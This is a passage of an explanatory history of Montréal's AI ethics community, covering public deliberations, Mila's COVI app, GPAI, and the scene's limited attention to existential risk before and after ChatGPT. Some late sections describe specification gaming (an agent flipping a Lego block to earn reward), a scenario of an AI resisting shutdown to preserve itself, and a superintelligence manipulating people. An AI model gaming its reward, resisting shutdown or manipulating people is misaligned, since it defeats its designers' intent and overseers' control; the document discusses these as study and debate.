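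Indigenous participants from several countries made a more serious criticism. They called UNESCO's process tokenistic, with the agenda already set and their session near the end. The lab's team largely accepted this. The draft existed before anyone asked Indigenous peoples about it, and the team had very little time before its report was due.

The team says its report contributed to UNESCO's second draft, and mentions a stronger emphasis on unequal power between countries and on local context. It is hard to know how much of this came from the workshops, because UNESCO also received more than 800 responses to an online consultation and held regional meetings with over 500 participants. The team wrote its account before UNESCO published the final recommendation in 2021, and left open whether the participants' views would survive in the final text.

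Next, the federal working group that Dilhac co-chaired held its 19 online workshops with the lab and CIFAR between 30 March and 13 May 2021. They drew 437 people, including 149 secondary-school students. The group had already commissioned an online survey of more than 1,200 people. In its report, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada describes people as broadly positive about AI's social benefits, but more cautious when considering personal or familiar uses in areas such as policing, justice and health.

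The finding is useful because it suggests that general surveys of attitudes to AI overstate how much people will accept. But most of the working group's eight recommendations concern education and public engagement. They include a free online course, information campaigns and high-speed internet across the country. One goes further and proposes dialogues in which the public would help write AI policy, including limits on the use of AI. Participants had also raised regulation, but the group considered it outside its mandate to increase awareness and build trust, and left it to a separate report.

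The workshops did not screen participants, and university graduates were again overrepresented. In its report, the working group also acknowledged "the omission of Indigenous consultation". The omission occurred even though Indigenous participants had complained about the UNESCO process only the summer before the workshops. The federal advisory council let the group continue, with a focus on communities it had missed. The lab's method remains available to others. According to the Montréal Declaration's *UNESCO’s Open Dialogue On AI*, OBVIA and Algora Lab worked with CIFAR to turn it into a guide for running deliberations.

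### Mila's contact-tracing app

Mila had a programme for the social side of AI, called AI for Humanity, but its most visible attempt to serve the public in these years was an app called COVI. Mila assembled a team of 50 soon after Canada's first lockdowns in March 2020. The app was the hardest practical test for a network that had spent over two years on principles, because the network's best-known scientist wanted millions of people to install software that handled their health data.

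Most contact-tracing apps at the time recorded which phones had been near each other and, when somebody tested positive, alerted that person's recent contacts. *COVI White Paper* (Alsdurf, Belliveau and colleagues, 2020), which Bengio co-wrote, proposed sending graded warnings before anyone had a test result.

COVI worked in four steps:

1. The user filled in a short questionnaire about age, health conditions and other details, and later added any symptoms.
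2. The phone used Bluetooth to record encounters with other users.
3. A machine-learning model on the phone, trained on data from volunteers, estimated whether the user had caught the virus and how contagious they had been on each recent day.
4. If the estimate for a past day changed substantially, the phone sent the new figure to the phones it had met that day, and those phones updated their own estimates.

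If two friends spent Monday together and one developed a fever on Thursday, her phone would raise its estimate of her risk on Monday and send the update to his. His phone could then advise him to stay home before he felt ill, when he might already be spreading the virus. A simple app would not have alerted him until she tested positive.

COVI would show users only recommendations, never their own risk level, because the team worried that people would react badly to a number. This is in tension with the Declaration, under which people should get reasons for decisions that affect their lives. The clause may not strictly apply, since COVI only gave advice, but a person advised to avoid their family would want to know why.

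The app kept personal details on the phone by default and deleted them on a rolling basis, typically after 30 days. Users could choose to share data for research under a pseudonym. An independent non-profit headed by two former judges, Louise Arbour and Louise Otis, would hold that data. It could never sell the data and had to delete it when the pandemic ended. Governments would get only aggregate figures, and nobody could use the app to enforce quarantine.

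Alsdurf and colleagues admitted that their graded messages carried more privacy risk than simple alerts. They accepted the extra risk because of the emergency and because they expected machine learning to slow the spread of the virus. The public had not yet used the app, so that benefit was still a forecast.

The federal government turned down COVI, Mila's COVID-19 contact-tracing app. Patriquin (2020) broke the news on 4 June in *Federal government rules out adoption of Mila Institute's COVID-19 contact-tracing app*, about two weeks after Mila had delivered a test version. An unnamed source told him that Ottawa was uneasy about how much data the app would collect, and that several provinces preferred simpler apps built on a system from Apple and Google, which recorded only proximity. Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, said the decision was the government's to make. Richard Janda, a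 McGill law professor on the project's steering committee, compared COVI to Betamax, the video format that lost to VHS although its admirers thought it was better.

He had some grounds for this. Patriquin cites an Oxford study that found the simpler apps less accurate. Those apps also did not fully work on iPhones older than the 6s, while COVI ran on older models. But the government's reported worry was reasonable too, because most of COVI's safeguards were promises about what would happen to sensitive data after people had entered it. An app that doesn't collect medical history needs far fewer promises and is easier to explain to a nervous public.

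MAIEI published its critique on 9 June, five days after Patriquin's article. In *Response to Mila's Proposal for a Contact Tracing App*, Cohen, Gupta and colleagues (2020) questioned how far the designers had considered diversity and whether people would use the app as the team assumed. They also saw unanswered questions about transparency, accountability and security. Given its timing, the paper probably played no part in the decision, but it shows that one Montréal organisation was willing to criticise another in public, even over a project led by Bengio. Camylle Lanteigne, one of the paper's authors, also worked on the UNESCO deliberation that Algora Lab ran with Mila that summer.

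*Federal, Ontario governments launching apps to aid contact-tracing efforts* (Patriquin and Hemmadi, 2020) reported on 18 June that Canada would use the Apple and Google system, with help from the Canadian companies Shopify and BlackBerry. In July, Mila's team announced in a note added to the white paper that it would not release COVI to the public, because competing apps would split the pool of users. The team still planned to publish the code and models for researchers and other governments.

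### GPAI and its Montréal centre

CEIMIA supported GPAI's working groups on responsible AI and data governance. Bengio co-chaired the responsible-AI group with Raja Chatila of Sorbonne University. GPAI's *Responsible AI Working Group Report* (2021) lists 35 experts from 20 countries, including employees of Facebook, IBM, DeepMind and OpenAI. Catherine Régis, one of the Declaration's drafters, was a member, and Dilhac was an observer. The group had grown to 64 experts by the following year, according to GPAI (2022).

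The group planned five committees. In 2021 it gave priority to two projects, on climate and social media, and shared a third, on drug discovery, with another group. Its planned committees on education and on auditing AI systems had no priority project that year. Of the five committees' topics, auditing was the closest to what the Declaration's team had recommended to governments.

The main proposal from the social media project's experts was that governments ask companies to measure users' relationship with harmful content through experiments the companies already run. Companies routinely show different versions of a recommendation algorithm to different groups of users to find out which keeps people's attention. Outsiders struggle to measure whether these algorithms push people towards harmful content, because they can't change the algorithm and see what happens. New Zealand's government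 invited one company to try the proposal.

The climate project produced a finished report in November 2021. Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change and AI*, made 48 recommendations to governments. David Rolnick was at McGill and Mila, and two CEIMIA employees supported the project. Most of the recommendations would help AI projects that reduce emissions or help people adapt to climate change, for example through shared climate data, research grants and training. Others are stricter:

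- Governments should avoid directly funding AI applications that work against climate goals.
- They should buy AI and computing services only from companies with a net-zero target that includes emissions from their suppliers and customers.
- Where appropriate, they should make organisations report the emissions from developing and using AI.

The rule on purchasing is the most practical of these, since a government could adopt it without a new law and large technology companies would notice. But 48 recommendations is a lot, and they aren't ranked, so a minister could pick the easy ones and ignore the rest. The project's leaders wrote that the report was "not a delivery plan". GPAI's experts later produced booklets to help put the work into practice.

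It is hard to find a government that changed course because of GPAI. In its 2022 annual report, GPAI's expert body called it vital that member countries turn the research into action, which suggests they had not done enough. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) concludes that GPAI struggled to find a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission.

In July 2024, GPAI merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The merged partnership kept GPAI's name and has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. CEIMIA continued after the merger and now runs practical projects together with centres in Paris and Tokyo, alongside the partnership's policy work. The OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community* lists nine projects for 2026, including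 one that mentors teams trying to apply responsible-AI principles.

In May 2026, CEIMIA led a workshop in Brazil where 75 officials and experts looked for new projects. It has also received non-government funding from Google.org, Google's charitable arm, for the first phase of a project on making countries' AI rules and technical standards compatible (Le Peuch, *CEIMIA in Action*, 2026).

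## How far did the scene stand from existential-risk safety before 2023?

Nearly all of the organisations' work, from hiring software to contact tracing, concerned technology that people could already build. Existential-risk safety hardly appeared in their public work, although people in Montréal knew of it. In July 2017, a few months before drafting of the Declaration began, the American funder Open Philanthropy gave Mila US$2.4 million to research the risks of advanced AI. Two of the professors who received the money, Bengio and Pineau, then helped write the Declaration, which does not mention those risks.

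### The nearest clauses in the Declaration

According to the preamble of the Montréal Declaration, AI could restrict people's choices, lower living standards, disrupt the job market, influence politics, widen inequality and damage ecosystems. Neither the preamble nor the ten principles mention human extinction, a loss of control, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. The "first danger" in the preamble is the illusion that people can master the future through calculation. This worry about relying too much on numbers would apply to quite simple software.

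Several clauses under the principle of prudence come close to existential-risk safety. One calls for mechanisms to limit harmful uses of dual-use AI research, meaning research that could serve good or bad ends. It would cover someone who used a drug-discovery system to design a poison, but not a system that pursued a harmful goal without anybody misusing it. The clause on restricting public access to dangerous algorithms also covers only misuse. Another clause requires safety tests before a product goes on the market. Such tests would help with advanced systems too, but a company could still run a dangerous one in its own laboratory.

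A clause under democratic participation comes closer. It says people must at all times be able to verify that AI systems "are doing what they were programed for". Whether this covers loss of control depends on what "programed for" means. In one experiment, researchers wanted a software agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The agent flipped the red block over instead. It did what its program rewarded, so on a literal reading it passes the check. If "programed for" means what the designers intended, it fails, and the clause demands a kind of verification that nobody can yet perform reliably on the most advanced systems. The drafters probably had something simpler in mind, such as an auditor checking that a hospital's scheduling software isn't also selling patient data.

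### Long-term risk in MAIEI's reports

The Lego example appears in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, where the staff call such behaviour, known as specification gaming, "very relevant and urgent". Only one of the volume's dozens of summaries is about existential risk. It covers an article proposing warning signs that should make people take the risk more seriously: fully self-driving cars, AI that could replace doctors, systems that formulate their own learning problems, and conversation software that can answer complex questions. The staff recommended this as a "middle path" between panic and dismissal. It was a sensible idea, and the last of the signs came less than two and a half years later, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

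In the third volume of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2021), a summary of an economics paper raises the possibility that superintelligence could push wages below what people need to survive. Another summary, of a paper about robot rights, contains the complaint that "real, present problems are being ignored for imaginary future ones". Because these are summaries of other people's work, they are weak evidence of what the institute believed. The institute's own description of the volume lists discrimination, labour, misinformation, privacy and security among the themes, but not existential risk.

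The June 2020 volume also covers *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), a paper about the split between researchers who study current AI and those who study far more advanced systems. It argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" combine separate questions, such as when a problem will arise and how capable the AI will be, and that this leads the two camps to misread each other. MAIEI's staff agreed and called the divide "artificial". *Bridging the Gap* (2021) describes a similar "fuzzy split" across AI policy, so Montréal was not unusual.

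### What Bengio and Maclure thought

Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023) that he had previously thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He had found it difficult to feel threatened because the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent compared with people. He had also expected human-level AI to work quite differently from current methods, which would make it hard to design safety mechanisms in advance.

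Bengio read a preprint of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell warns of highly capable AI systems that behave in ways people did not intend. Bengio understood the argument intellectually, but had "not fully digested what it meant emotionally". He continued his own research, which aimed to give deep learning the ability to reason deliberately.

Bengio wrote this after a very public change of mind, and people often misremember their past opinions. But his writing from 2018, when the Declaration came out, supports part of his account. He recalls wanting rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and both problems were among the dangers he wrote about that year.

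Bengio also writes that it "never even crossed my mind" to ask whether some code should stay out of the public's hands, yet the Declaration he helped draft has a clause on exactly that. Perhaps another drafter wrote the clause, or he didn't connect it with his own research. Open Philanthropy reported in 2017 that his perspective on AI safety overlapped significantly with its own. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, another text from 2023, he writes that the topic had interested him for about a decade. He seems to have considered the risk worth some research without letting it change his view of where the field was going.

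Jocelyn Maclure, one of the philosophers on the drafting committee, was more sceptical. His short opinion column, *The new AI spring* (Maclure, 2020), has "a deflationary view" in its subtitle. He knew the opposing case, and cited Russell and other writers who take superintelligence seriously, including Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark. He and Russell later wrote a chapter, *AI for Humanity* (Maclure and Russell, 2021), on the technology's global challenges.

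Maclure explained his doubts more fully in Obvia, IVADO and Mila's *The Major Risks of Generative AI* (2024), a set of written answers that followed a panel in August 2023. He argued that animal intelligence came from a long evolution that let living things adapt and reproduce, and that some of its properties may be impossible without living cells. Human thinking also involves desires, emotions and intuitions, and one influential theory holds that it depends on a body acting in a natural and cultural environment. Giving an AI system a robot body might not make up for these differences. Doubting that human-level AI is achievable therefore does not require believing in anything supernatural. He also saw no good reason to think that "inorganic entities with no will of their own" would try to dominate humanity or be able to do so.

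A system can cause this kind of trouble without desires or a will if it has a goal that differs from what its makers wanted and enough competence to pursue it. The agent that flipped the Lego block, for example, had no will. Maclure's argument therefore depends on the claim that machines without living bodies can't become competent enough, and AI's progress since 2020 has weakened that claim considerably.

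### Open Philanthropy's grants to Mila

Over four years, the 2017 grant gave US$1.6 million to Bengio and his co-investigators at Université de Montréal and US$800,000 to Pineau and her McGill colleague Doina Precup. Open Philanthropy explained in *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017), a page titled with Mila's earlier name, that it wanted more technical safety research and more people who understood both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. It believed that many of the most talented researchers spent time in Bengio's laboratory before moving on, so students who took up safety research there might carry it to other universities and companies.

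Bengio was free to choose his projects. Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about parts of his plan, but the funder expected disagreement in such a new field and considered the grant worthwhile even if he followed the plan exactly. It intended to decide on a renewal in 2020. It would probably give more money if the work progressed well and led to a better shared understanding of the research, but would probably stop if Bengio spent half or more of the grant on directions it found unpromising.

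Bengio had told the funder that he could productively use at most an additional US$400,000 a year for safety research, and he received the full amount. Safety research at Mila in 2017 was therefore limited by how few people worked on it, not by a lack of money.

The whole safety grant came to US$600,000 a year, or about $750,000 at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for a later grant (roughly $1.24 to the US dollar). That is half of OBVIA's $1.5 million a year, but it went to three professors and their colleagues, while OBVIA's budget had to support a whole research network. The grant was small compared with Mila's other income, equal to about 5% of the public money in the institute's accounts for the year to March 2019.

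It is hard to establish what research the grant produced. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) was safety research from McGill and Mila in the right period, but the grant may not have funded it. The paper used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn rewards. Its agents chose among short routines, each with its own start and end conditions, and learned to avoid situations where the outcome was highly uncertain. A delivery robot trained this way might take a longer route because the short one is sometimes icy. This is useful engineering, but an agent could avoid every uncertain situation and still pursue the wrong goal.

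Open Philanthropy lists only one other grant to Mila, of US$237,931 in November 2021, for research on whether AI systems could be conscious and whether people would owe them moral consideration (Open Philanthropy, *Mila*). Mila's partners in the project were Université de Montréal and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied threats to humanity's survival. The subject is closer to the welfare of AI systems than to control over them. Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy, also lists US$2 million over two years for AI safety research at Mila. That entry is undated, so the grant may have come after 2022. The public record doesn't show why the 2017 grant had no listed renewal.

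### Why so little of this reached the ethics work

Long timelines explain much of why the scene paid little attention to loss of control. If human-level AI is a century away, a committee writing rules for hospitals and employers can reasonably leave it to others. But timelines can't fully explain the gap, because an organiser at a Declaration workshop defended discussing risks fifty years ahead, according to an anonymous professor who attended. A group willing to discuss killer robots on that timescale could also have discussed loss of control.

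The organisations' mandates also gave funders little reason to ask whether AI might cause a catastrophe. The FRQ wanted research on AI's effects on society, and the province's advisers hoped responsible AI would help the region compete. This explanation is inferred from their stated goals, and it would be stronger if a funder were known to have rejected a proposal on catastrophic risk.

Researchers also faced social pressure not to discuss existential risk. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, told Canada's Parliament that he went to study under Bengio after discovering deep learning in 2012, already worried that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. He had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that almost nobody was thinking about it. He said the subject was "taboo" for most of his time in the field, and researchers feared for their careers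 if they raised it.

Krueger now campaigns on existential risk, so he may remember people discussing it less than they did. A strict taboo is also hard to reconcile with a US$2.4 million grant in 2017. Still, he and Bengio both say the risk had little influence on the field's ordinary work.

The ethics and safety communities were less separate in Montréal than elsewhere. Bengio and Pineau were involved in both, although most of the lawyers, design professors and union officials who took part in the Declaration probably had little contact with safety research. At least some of the drafters knew about existential risk, and Bengio's own account suggests that he thought it could wait.

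There is a good case that Montreal's AI ethics community was right to prioritize present harms. By 2018, software was already sorting job applicants and directing police patrols, and the people it harmed had few remedies. Nobody had a system resembling superintelligence to test safety measures on. Much of what the Montreal Declaration asked for, such as outside checks, error reports and tests before release, is also useful against the risks of more advanced AI.

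The argument that they left a gap is mainly about time. Research on controlling AI and building public institutions both take years, so people who wait until the danger is obvious may start too late. Krueger told Parliament that the silence had "set back by years critical public conversations". The drafters could also easily have included the risk. The Declaration even has a clause against encouraging cruelty towards robots that look like people or animals, and adding one on systems that escape their operators' control would not have crowded out the rest. It was reasonable to give present harms most of the attention, but it is harder to justify giving this risk almost none when the best-known drafter had a grant to study it.

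### After ChatGPT

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4 then reasoned better still, probably through more computing power and longer training or more data, without any new design principle. He cut his estimate of the time to human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He also read more about safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. In 2023 he signed a letter asking for more caution with systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a statement initiated by Krueger, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

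Some of Bengio's colleagues at Mila disagreed in public. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023), an essay with three Mila researchers among its four authors, accepted that extinction was possible but called it extremely unlikely. It argued that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and could not do without them until machines ran everything from mines to data centres. People, it said, could intervene at each step towards such an economy. The essay also argued that governments and researchers have limited attention, and that multiplying a tiny probability by an infinite harm can make any other problem look unimportant. It cited the Declaration as a call to act on present problems such as surveillance and fake videos.

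Their point about attention is fair, but the checkpoints are less reassuring. People would have to notice each one and agree to stop there, while companies and governments competed to go further. Richards and colleagues also considered whether a superintelligent system might manipulate people into building what it needed. They proposed teaching people about AI and developing tools against manipulation, much as companies now do against email scams. These measures seem weak against a system far cleverer than the people it targets.

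The written answers came out of a panel held on 14 August 2023 at Bengio's initiative. Obvia, IVADO and Mila published them the following April, with some funding from the FRQ. In them, Bengio named three main risks: deliberate misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. In his simplest scenario for loss of control, people give a powerful AI the goal of preserving itself, and it does everything it can to avoid being stopped. Sonja Solomun, a communication researcher at McGill, answered the same question by pointing to the power of a handful of companies and the biases in training data. Langlois, by then Obvia's chief executive, called questions about whether machines would surpass or replace people "relatively speculative". Bengio and Maclure disagreed about superintelligence, but both wanted binding regulation soon.

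Canada's publicly funded AI research has since come to include work on extinction risk. Krueger returned to Montréal as a professor, and in 2025 he received a chair at Mila for work on reducing that risk, according to CIFAR's *David Krueger*. The national programme that funds his chair had also funded Dilhac's. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* lists his university post as "Robust, Reasoning and Responsible AI", so the word "responsible" now covers a danger that the Declaration's drafters left out.

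Bengio has gone much further than he did in 2023. The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct* reports his warning that extinction could come within a decade. He now runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to design AI to be safe from the start, and expects its US$30 million to cover about 18 months of basic research. That is roughly US$20 million a year, fifty times what he told Open Philanthropy he could use in 2017.
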